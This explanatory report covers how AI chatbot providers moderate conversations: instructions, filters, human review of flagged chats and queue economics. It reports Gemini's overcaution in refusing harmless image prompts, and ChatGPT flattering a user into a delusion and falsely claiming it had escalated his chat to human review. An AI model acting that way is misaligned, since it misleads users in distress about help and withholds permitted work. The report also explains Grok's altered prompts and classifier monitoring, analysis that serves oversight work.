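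Routing sends a conversation to a model that is likely to handle it better. For example, OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would route conversations with users in acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected, because its tests showed that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. A provider can also keep the same model and switch it to a stricter mode, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra for higher-risk accounts. Both methods depend on the system recognising the right conversations or accounts.

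### Gemini's images of people

Google gave its chatbot Gemini the ability to generate images of people in February 2024. Users soon shared pictures Gemini had made of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from 1943. Gemini also refused some ordinary requests. Google switched the feature off about three weeks after the launch.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google wanted a request for football players or someone walking a dog to produce a range of people, but its tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He added that the model had become far more cautious than intended and treated harmless prompts as sensitive.

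Many observers assumed that Gemini was adding words about ethnicity to users' prompts. Raghavan never mentions rewriting prompts, and "tuning" could also mean changes to the model itself. The mistake would be much the same either way, because Google applied a sensible default to requests that already implied an ethnicity without stating it, such as a request for a German soldier in 1943.

Testing requests for pictures of footballers and dog walkers would not have exposed this problem. The testers also needed to request historical scenes and people of a particular group, where the correct behaviour was to leave the picture unchanged. Google promised extensive testing before restoring the feature, which it began to do in August 2024 with a newer image model.

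### Two failures of Grok's system prompt

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to unrelated conversations. In one example from VentureBeat, a user had asked why business software is hard to replace.

xAI explained that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI normally reviewed such changes, but the person had bypassed the review. The company did not say who it was or how they had done it.

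The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces a since-deleted post in which the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin attributed a prompt change to an employee who had not asked anyone for confirmation. If both accounts are accurate, xAI had known for about three months that one employee could alter Grok's behaviour across X.

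After the May incident, xAI promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed. Mandatory review addresses the cause most directly. Publication helps outsiders notice a change, but usually only after it has taken effect.

Grok failed again on 8 July, when it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had added a public instruction over the preceding holiday weekend that Grok should not avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI removed that instruction on 8 July, but later said different text had caused the failure.

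According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced the posts to a software update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. The update had brought back old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. The instructions stayed live for 16 hours before the company paused Grok's replies.

xAI looked for the responsible lines by removing parts of the instructions and comparing the results. Willison (2025) quotes the three it identified. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another asked it to understand the tone and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The last asked it to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". xAI found that these lines could lead Grok to put an engaging answer ahead of its other values and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread.

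The instruction to match the thread's tone might have worked well in a discussion about football, but a model that follows it in a thread full of abuse will write abuse. Testers who tried the prompt only on polite questions would have missed the problem.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called xAI's explanation "a flimsy excuse" and traced the problem to Musk's efforts to build his political views into the model. The timing partly supports xAI's explanation, because the company noticed the posts within hours of the update, while the public instruction had been in place for days. But the public instruction may have made matters worse. xAI's revised prompt also included a version of that instruction, but required solid evidence for politically incorrect claims.

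xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. The May reforms had dealt mainly with employees who edited the prompt, but in July the unwanted lines came in through an update to other software. A company can guard against this by recording the full text that reaches the model and comparing it with the approved version after every update.

Editing the system prompt did not give xAI complete control over Grok's answers. A *New York Times* analysis, reported by The Decoder, found that Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination. A line in the system prompt can quickly and easily shift many answers, but the model's training still influences them.

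### Voting answers in the app and through the API

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface.

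That is plausible, because several of Anthropic's election measures are part of Claude.ai. The app has the system prompt with the neutrality instructions and a banner that directs people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. A developer who uses the API has to write a system prompt and switch on web search. But the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. If so, the missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. Comparing both versions' answers to the same questions on the same days would settle the matter.

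The neutrality instructions would not have corrected a wrong registration deadline, because the model needs current facts for that. Providers were adding such facts during the month of the test. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported in mid-October that Claude would draw on a database from Democracy Works, the nonprofit behind TurboVote. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that data from the same organisation was live in ChatGPT. October's error rates may therefore combine answers from before and after these changes.

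ChatGPT did better in a test by the States United Democracy Center, where its rate of verifiable factual errors fell from 8.2% in autumn 2025 to zero that winter. But it gave incomplete lists of candidates for nearly 90% of questions about races for governor, so its score depends heavily on whether omissions count as errors.

These questions became much more common as the vote approached. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that in a sample week before mid-October, 0.51% of American conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting. The share was above 5% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

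### When to instruct and when to filter

In the sample week, only about 0.002% of conversations broke Anthropic's election rules. Roughly 250 conversations were about elections for every violation, so a filter that blocked the whole topic would have stopped many legitimate questions. Google restricted Gemini's answers on elections in 2024 despite this drawback. An instruction to stay neutral and look up current information suits a subject better when nearly every user deserves an answer and the provider mainly cares about the quality of the answers.

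Instructions also suit cases where the right answer depends on the setting. A children's cookery app and a bar's recipe app can use the same model with different system prompts. Writing a filter for each difference would take far more work, and a filter in the children's app could only block a recipe that contains port, not suggest using stock instead.

A filter is better than relying on the model when even a rare failure would do serious harm. The model's judgement adds nothing when someone uploads a known child abuse image. If a jailbreak makes the model ignore its instructions and answer a question about weapons, a separate classifier can still block the answer.

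A bad edit to a system prompt can also do more damage than a faulty word-list entry, which affects only the messages that match it. A new line in the prompt can affect any answer, as the user with a question about business software discovered. To test such a line, the company has to generate new answers to a broad sample of requests, including many unrelated to the change, and repeat each request several times because the answers vary.

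A reminder triggered by a classifier limits this risk because it appears only in flagged conversations. But it works only if the model follows it, so a provider also needs to filter the model's answers to the most dangerous requests.

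## People who review flagged conversations

Filters and instructions act while the user waits for an answer. Human review usually comes later and can lead to steps that providers hesitate to leave to software, such as a report to the police. OpenAI explained its procedure for ChatGPT in two posts, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) and *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

### From a flag to a decision

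Suppose a user spends several evenings writing about a man who wants revenge on the manager who dismissed him, and then asks how visitors get past an office building's reception desk. One of OpenAI's automated systems flags the chat. These systems analyse the user's behaviour as well as the text.

A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation, and considers any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. If earlier chats contain chapter outlines and a request to make the manager more likeable, the user is probably writing a thriller. If they contain a real company's name and the user's own dismissal letter, the question about the reception desk is much more worrying. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because software can detect signs of danger without fully capturing intent.

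Reviewers work in secure systems and have limited access to information about the user. OpenAI does not say whether reviewers see a name or an e-mail address. They must at least be able to link a chat to an account, since they consider behaviour over time and a ban can extend to the user's other accounts.

The reviewer has to judge both whether the user broke OpenAI's usage policies and whether the user may commit violence. The answers can differ. Someone who asks for help writing a nasty anonymous letter breaks the rule on harassment but may not plan to hurt anyone. Someone else might describe a real plan for violence in detail while asking ChatGPT only for a bus timetable.

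The table lists the possible outcomes, most of which come from OpenAI's 2026 post. The automatic measures in the second row are newer. Constantin (2026) reported them in October in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*.

| Outcome | Circumstances |
|---|---|
| No action, or low priority | The chat breaks no rule or poses little risk |
| ChatGPT ends the chat; after several such chats, OpenAI may pause the account | The user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone |
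| Ban | The user has committed a serious offence, such as using ChatGPT to help plan violence |
| In-depth investigation | The case shows signs of potentially serious harm in the real world |
| Message to parents | A teenager with a linked account shows possible signs of acute distress |
| Report to the police | The chat indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others |

Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions a formal warning for ChatGPT users, though a temporary pause has much the same effect. A ban can cover a person's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to detect new ones. Users can appeal.

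Only a small share of cases reach the in-depth investigation, where staff assess the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. A case can end in both a ban and a police report.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. ChatGPT was supposed to direct these users to crisis lines instead. The later post omits this statement, but its test for contacting the police still covers only harm to others.

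Parents can receive an alert by e-mail, text message or push notification. It contains only what they need to keep the teenager safe, and they cannot read the chats. An alert goes out only if the family has linked the accounts, the software detects the teenager's distress and, by OpenAI's description, reviewers detect it too. The system has not always worked, according to a report that Chakarian (2026) covered for the *Los Angeles Times* in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

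### Contractors who read chats to improve the model

OpenAI also pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations for a different purpose. They rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies so that OpenAI can improve them. Cox (2026) described this work in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media that used leaked internal documents and real prompts. The documents show the contractors teaching ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human.

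This resembles the labelling work behind moderation classifiers, but the contractors mainly judge ChatGPT's behaviour rather than the user's. An ordinary chat about a divorce or a job application is useful for that, so contractors may read conversations of people who have done nothing suspicious. They sometimes see whole conversations. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their chats.

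The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI also tries to remove personal information before they receive a chat, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Removing a name does little if the remaining details identify the person. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) points out that summaries from ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores facts about a user for later chats, can give the contractors more context. For example, a question about a rash reveals little about who asked it, but a summary saying that the user teaches at a village school and has twins may identify them.

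Users can turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", but according to IBTimes UK this does not remove earlier chats that were already eligible for review. OpenAI's description of its safety review, by contrast, mentions no way to opt out. An opt-out would defeat the review's purpose, because people planning violence could use it.

In Europe, the legal question is whether users know enough about the practice. Constantin (2026) noted in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that the EU's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting people's data has the duty to inform them. OpenAI therefore could not leave it to the firms or people it hires to inform users. If OpenAI says only that it uses chats to improve its services, most people may not realize that a stranger could read them.

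Other providers use similar methods. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review to improve its models. Two weeks after the article on Project Lily, *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors were reviewing prompts and uploaded images from Microsoft's Copilot and encountering large numbers of requests for sexual images. Even people hired to improve a product can therefore end up doing some of a moderator's unpleasant work.

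### A team that cannot keep up

A much smaller group handles dangerous chats at OpenAI. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. Sarah, who used to do such work, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living.

Her comparison suggests one way the job differs from moderating a social network, where most removed posts were meant for an audience. A ChatGPT reviewer reads things that people may have told nobody else, and often cannot find out what happened to those people afterwards.

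Delay is a particular problem for a procedure that depends on imminent risk. If a user writes on Monday about attacking someone on Wednesday and a reviewer opens the chat on Friday, the reviewer can ban the account but can no longer prevent the attack. A backlog also affects harmless cases, because nobody knows they are harmless until someone has read them.

OpenAI called the team small in August 2025. Its two posts don't give the number of reviewers, the number of chats they receive or the usual wait, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether staffing has kept pace with ChatGPT's growth. One argument for a small team is privacy, because fewer people have access to intimate conversations. But with a smaller team, more chats wait or go unread unless the software gets better at selecting cases.

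Reviewers also see only the kinds of conversations that someone has decided to look for. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times.

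### Allan Brooks asks for a human

In May 2025 ChatGPT persuaded a user named Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. It urged him to warn the National Security Agency and encouraged him to build a tractor beam. The delusion lasted nearly a month, and the transcripts total more than a million words.

Steven Adler, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI for four years, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. When he ran OpenAI's own safety tools on the text, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks (Adler, 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*). It is unclear whether OpenAI was using such classifiers on ChatGPT's conversations at the time, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

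Adler's result shows that existing software could have detected this case, but not how many healthy conversations the same tools would flag. ChatGPT also agrees enthusiastically with people who are planning a birthday party or starting a small business, and a provider that sent every such chat to a reviewer would need an enormous staff. The repeated flags and the length of Brooks's conversation would have helped distinguish it from these.

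The flags also concerned the chatbot's answers. Brooks was not trying to misuse ChatGPT, and a review system built around bannable offences does little to help someone like him. A ban would have ended the conversation without any explanation that the discoveries were false. It might have been better to move the chat to another model, correct the false claims and suggest that he talk to someone he trusted.

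When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". When he asked whether that was true, ChatGPT said that his distress had automatically set off a critical moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later it added that the chat was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

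ChatGPT had invented all of this. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review and cannot see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. Adler told *Fortune*, as quoted by Futurism, that the pretence was "very disturbing and scary", even to someone who had worked at the company.

The false answer was dangerous because a user who believes help is coming may stop looking for it. Adler mentions another distressed user, who died in April 2025 and had believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Adler recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. Both are simple compared with recognising a delusion.

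Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff. He described severe psychological harm, offered the transcripts and warned that other users might be less lucky. After an automated exchange, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing what it remembered. He asked for his case to go to the safety or legal team and got a general message about chatbots making mistakes. He tried a third time, with files of excerpts, and got no better response.

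Adler sympathised with the support staff, who receive a huge number of questions and often have no training in helping users in crisis. But Brooks had identified the conversation himself, explained the danger and asked for escalation, so better automated detection would not have solved this part of the problem. OpenAI needed a reliable way for its support desk to pass such reports to people who could investigate.

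### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that 27 people were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In June 2025 Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI flagged the account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities", according to its statement in 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, as *The Wall Street Journal* first reported and The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarised. Some thought the chats pointed to real-world violence and urged the company's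 leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it.

OpenAI later said that the activity had not met its threshold for referral to the police, and The Jerusalem Post reported the same. The company's policy was to alert the authorities only when the risk was imminent, because broader reporting could cause unintended harm.

After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) with information about the suspect, as Staff Sergeant Kris Clark confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* describes a second account that Van Rootselaar created after her first was banned. Canadian officials demanded an explanation from OpenAI.

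Unlike in the Brooks case, the filter flagged the chats, and someone at OpenAI read them, recognised them as serious and raised them with management. A more sensitive classifier or a larger review team would not have changed the decision, which depended on what counted as an imminent threat.

It is much less certain that a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have received a report about violent scenarios eight months before the shooting, and OpenAI had not identified an imminent plan. They might have visited the family, found grounds to act or closed the file. But they could have compared the chats with anything else they knew about her, which OpenAI could not do.

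Hindsight can also distort judgments of the decision, because the employees could not know which of the users who wrote about shootings would commit one. A fair assessment would require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI banned in 2025 and how many of their owners went on to hurt someone. A rule to report every such account would be easy to defend if there were ten, but if there were 50,000, most of the reports would concern people who were never going to attack anyone.

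OpenAI has since changed its description of the criteria. In August 2025, a case had to involve "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" before the company might refer it. In its April 2026 post, OpenAI still requires an imminent and credible risk, but calls the criteria flexible because a dangerous user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. It also uses firmer wording, replacing "may refer" with "notify".

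Tumbler Ridge probably influenced the change, but this is an inference because the post does not mention it. The new text relaxes what a reviewer needs to see in a chat before concluding that violence is near, but still requires that conclusion. OpenAI could apply the April wording to Van Rootselaar's first account and reach either answer, depending on how much weight it gave to several days of violent scenarios with no stated plan.

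### More than 200 police referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and said that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI did not name the countries or agencies involved, give a figure for any earlier quarter, or say how many referrals led to an arrest or concerned a threat to a specific person.

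The referral count also comes without a denominator. Cox put the number of ChatGPT users at more than 900 million, which would mean roughly one referral for every 4.5 million users in the quarter, or a little over two a day worldwide. By that measure, OpenAI very rarely reports people. Referring one user in 100,000 would mean sending the police about 9,000 reports a quarter.

To judge the reviewers, outsiders would need a more useful denominator than the number of users. They would need to know how many chats the software flagged, how many a person read and how many went to an in-depth investigation, as well as how many referrals the police considered unfounded. Arrests are an imperfect measure of success, because officers can arrest an innocent person, and a visit that calms a dangerous situation may not lead to an arrest.

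OpenAI supported its claim about disrupted plots with links to two news stories. One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI gave information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities detained the man for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

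If the 54 days were continuous, the detention began around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter started, and the case is not one of the 200. It may still show that referrals can work, since a child could have been in serious danger, but the accusation was unproven when OpenAI cited it. The other story, about cyberstalking in South Palm Beach, Florida, does not obviously involve a violent plot.

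OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. It will explain how OpenAI detects and investigates violence, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". According to Rijo, OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically. The company could therefore keep its promise without publishing the figures that would reveal mistakes.

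### Prevention, privacy and wrongful reports

The argument for reporting more cases is that a missed attack can kill many people, which is far worse than the fright of a mistaken police visit. OpenAI also sometimes has evidence that nobody else has, because users may tell a chatbot what they hide from family and friends. After Tumbler Ridge, many people think the employees who wanted to call the police were right.

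Violent fiction, angry fantasies and intrusive thoughts are far more common than attacks, so looser criteria for reporting users to the police would mostly add reports about harmless people. A wrongful report can lead to a search or detention, and a visit from armed officers can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. If people learn that angry messages may reach the police, some will stop confiding in ChatGPT, including a few it might have persuaded to get help.

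Therapists have faced a similar conflict for decades. In its 1976 *Tarasoff* decision, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. In a post on teen safety, freedom and privacy, OpenAI argued that conversations with AI deserve protection like that of other privileged conversations, with exceptions for threats to someone's life and plans to harm others. But a reviewer has only the text, and may not know whether the user is joking or even whether the account holder wrote it, while a therapist has usually met the patient and can ask another question before calling anyone.

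The quality of a report to the police is especially important. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police received less context than OpenAI considers necessary for its own reviewers. The replies could show that the chatbot had proposed a role-play, or that the man kept returning to the subject after the chatbot tried to change it. Providers could reduce the risk of wrongful reports by sending the full relevant exchange and asking the police what came of each report.

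Less drastic measures can also help in cases that fall short of the threshold for a police report. If the only alternative is a ban, it may leave a dangerous person angry and free to open another account. OpenAI already alerts some parents, and in April 2026 it announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact who could be notified. These alerts suit cases of distress better than cases of planned violence, since a relative may be the intended victim.

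OpenAI's privacy plans could make human review harder. In a post about its dispute with *The New York Times* over user data, OpenAI described a long-term plan to encrypt messages on the user's device so that even the company could not read them. Automated systems would look for danger, and only serious misuse and critical risks could reach a small, vetted team. That would protect most users from curious employees and contractors. But if the system forwarded only the message that triggered the flag, the reviewer could not tell whether a question about a reception desk came from the novelist or the dismissed employee.

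## Deciding which cases go to a person

OpenAI's small review team cannot keep up with the chats it already receives, and no provider could hire enough people to read all its traffic. A provider therefore has to decide which conversations its reviewers see and which it leaves to software. It also needs a way to check the conversations that no person reviews.

### How many flags reach the reviewers

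Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations a day, and 100 of them break a rule. Suppose also that a fast classifier reads every conversation and flags 90% of the violations (its recall) and 0.5% of the acceptable conversations. Reviewers then get 90 real violations and about 5,000 false alarms a day, so only 1.8% of the flagged conversations break a rule.

At three minutes each, the flags take about 255 hours to review. If a reviewer can review for six hours in a shift, the provider needs 43 reviewers on duty every day, and each will find about two violations among some 120 conversations. False positives account for nearly all of this work. Raising the classifier's recall from 90% to 95% would add only five cases to the queue, while halving its false-positive rate would remove 2,500.

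The provider can also chain classifiers, so that a slower, more accurate one rechecks whatever the fast one flags. If the slow classifier keeps 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones, 81 real and 250 false flags remain. Reviewing these 331 cases takes about 17 hours, and almost a quarter of them are real. But the slow classifier also discards nine violations that the fast one had caught, so overall recall falls to 81%.

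The slow classifier's false-positive rate of 5% is good enough only because it reads so few conversations.

The calculation assumes that the classifiers' errors are independent, so the slow classifier makes mistakes as often on flagged conversations as on any others. That is probably too optimistic for the false flags. The fast classifier's false positives include thrillers, questions about murder trials and jokes about strangling the printer, and the slow classifier may wrongly flag them too. If it kept 40% of these false positives instead of 5%, the reviewers would have about 2,080 cases and 104 hours of work.

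Shared mistakes do less damage when the classifiers miss violations. If the slow classifier would miss only the ten violations that the fast one already missed, it keeps all 90 that the fast one flagged, and recall stays at 90%. A provider can test the slow classifier on a sample of the fast one's actual flags instead of guessing how well it will do on them.

### Allow, block or review

A classifier's score allows finer sorting than a simple flag. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 (in any unit) to a missed violation, 5 to a wrongly blocked conversation, and 1 to a review. Suppose, for the moment, that reviewers are always right. If p is the probability that a conversation breaks the rule, then the expected loss is 100p for allowing it, 5(1 − p) for blocking it, and 1 for reviewing it, whatever p is.

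Allowing is cheapest when 100p is less than 1, or p is below 0.01. Blocking is cheapest when 5(1 − p) is less than 1, or p is above 0.8. Cases in between should go to a person. Without reviewers, the provider would have a single threshold where 100p equals 5(1 − p), at a p of about 0.048. The expected cost of a mistake is highest there, at about 4.8 per conversation, so a review saves the most at that point. If a review cost more than 4.8, no case would be worth sending to a person.

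The table applies these costs to a day's traffic in the example.

| Policy | Reviewer-hours | Violations missed | Acceptable conversations blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Block all the fast classifier's flags | 0 | 10 | 5,000 | 26,000 |
| Review all the fast classifier's flags | 255 | 10 | 0 | 6,090 |
| Block what both classifiers flag | 0 | 19 | 250 | 3,150 |
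| Review what both classifiers flag | 17 | 19 | 0 | 2,231 |

The slow classifier dismisses 4,759 flags, of which nine (0.2%) are real. This is well below the 1% threshold, so it makes sense to let them through without review. Reviewing them would cost 4,759 and prevent harm worth 900. Blocking everything the fast classifier flags is worse than having no filter.

The thresholds depend heavily on the weight given to each outcome, which is a value judgement. If a provider gave each miss a weight of 10,000, as it might for the sexual abuse of children, the lower threshold would fall to 0.0001 and people should read all 5,090 flags. The upper threshold depends on what the provider does to the user. Wrongly banning an account does more harm than wrongly withholding one answer. If a wrongful ban has a weight of 50 instead of 5, software should ban someone without review only when p is above 0.98.

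The rule also needs real probabilities, and a score of 0.8 does not always mean that 80% of such conversations are violations. To find the real probability, the provider can collect reviewed conversations with scores near 0.8 and count the violations. If 30% are violations, then p is 0.3 and those cases should go to a reviewer. The provider has to repeat the count when its traffic changes, because the same score corresponds to a lower probability when violations become rarer.

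Real reviewers make mistakes, and the case for human review is quite sensitive to how often they do. If they miss one violation in ten and wrongly block one acceptable conversation in twenty, the expected cost of a review becomes 1 + 10p + 0.25(1 − p). The lower threshold rises only from 0.01 to 0.014, but the upper one drops from 0.8 to about 0.25. At a probability of 0.5, the reviewer's possible miss alone adds 5 to the expected cost, while blocking the conversation automatically costs only 2.5. In the example, reviewing what both classifiers flag would now cost about 3,100 a day, only slightly less than blocking all of it automatically.

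Delay has much the same effect as a reviewer's misses. If a tenth of the harm happens while a case waits, every real violation does at least 10 units of harm even when the reviewer gets it right. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) points out that people play no part in moderation when a model generates its answer, so for a chatbot the share of harm done before review may be far larger.

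### When there are more cases than reviewers can read

Suppose the provider can pay for only ten reviewer-hours a day, enough for 200 of the 331 cases. If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, the backlog grows by 131 a day. After a month, the backlog exceeds 3,900 cases, and a new case waits nearly three weeks for review.

Fixed thresholds send the same kinds of cases to reviewers on a quiet Sunday as on the day after a terrorist attack. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) developed a mathematical alternative for social platforms. They illustrate the scale with Facebook, which had about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023, or about four million posts per reviewer each month.

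They also object that the usual thresholds depend only on the average harm of a type of post. Suppose half of all mild insults do 0.1 units of harm and the other half are harmless banter with a benefit of 0.1 units. They are exactly borderline on average, but software that allows them all does only 0.05 units of harm per case. Suppose also that 95% of questions about medicine doses have a benefit of 1 unit each, and 5% are dangerous and do 10 units of harm each. These questions are clearly worth allowing on average, yet software that allows them all does 0.5 units of harm per case, ten times as much. A reviewer therefore does more good by reading the questions about doses, even though the insults are closer to borderline.

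Lykouris and Weng weigh this avoidable loss against congestion. Their algorithm multiplies the loss from leaving a post to software by how long the post will matter and by a chosen weight. If the number of similar posts already waiting for review is smaller than the result, the new post joins the queue. Otherwise, software decides alone. Reviewers take their next post from the type with the most waiting, adjusted for how hard each type is to review.

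This rule has a proven limit on how much worse it can do than an ideal benchmark with the same reviewing capacity. The limit grows with the square root of the longest time a post matters, so if posts matter 100 times as long, it rises only tenfold. If software decides everything, or people review everything, the gap from the benchmark can grow in proportion to that time. No deterministic policy can improve on square-root growth.

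The proof assumes that reviewers never err and that a post keeps doing harm until someone removes it. A chatbot's answer, however, goes to one person and may do most of its harm at once. The model therefore suits decisions about accounts better than decisions about single answers, because an account stays open until someone closes it.

Training a classifier only on cases that people review can also leave its errors uncorrected. If the classifier wrongly treats some kind of conversation as harmless, nobody reviews those conversations, so the training data has no verdicts to correct the error. Lykouris and Weng address this by occasionally sending reviewers a case mainly for what the classifier can learn from it. Only one such case may wait for review at a time, so that they don't crowd out other cases.

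A provider that handles several kinds of violation also has to rank them by severity. Suppose one flag has a 5% chance of being a planned attack, where a miss would do 10,000 units of harm, and another has a 60% chance of being harassment, where a miss would do 100. The expected harm is 500 for the possible attack and 60 for the possible harassment, but a queue sorted by probability would put the harassment first. Even if the possible attack takes fifteen minutes to read and the harassment takes three, the attack should come first, because its expected harm per minute of review is about 33, compared with 20 for the harassment. But if strict ranking means that nobody ever reaches the minor cases, users will learn that some rules aren't enforced, so a provider might reserve part of each shift for those cases.

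All these rules send a person the cases where software is likely to go wrong. That helps only if the person is likely to do better. "Learning to defer", a family of methods that Lykouris and Weng build on, can train software to take this into account. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) describes training that minimises the sum of the software's errors on the cases it keeps and the reviewers' errors on the cases it passes on. This requires examples with both the reviewers' answers and the correct ones. Software trained this way might learn not to send slang to reviewers who don't speak the language, even when its own confidence is low.

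### Whether people and machines decide better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with help from AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

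The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations where people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI outperformed people. One experiment in the collection used the same interface and equally accurate software for different tasks. The software recognised fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people alone. People who could see the software's prediction reached 69%, so they would have done better to accept it every time. For photographs of birds, the software was again 73% accurate, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help.

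Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. The result on fake reviews should worry any provider that gives reviewers the final decision without having measured their accuracy, because spotting fake reviews is a moderation task. If Meta's new systems really are more accurate than its review teams on adult sexual solicitation, letting those teams overrule the software in those cases could well make decisions worse.

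Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers and found the same pattern. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed work, which is slow to appear, so many of the models in it are probably weaker than those in use now.

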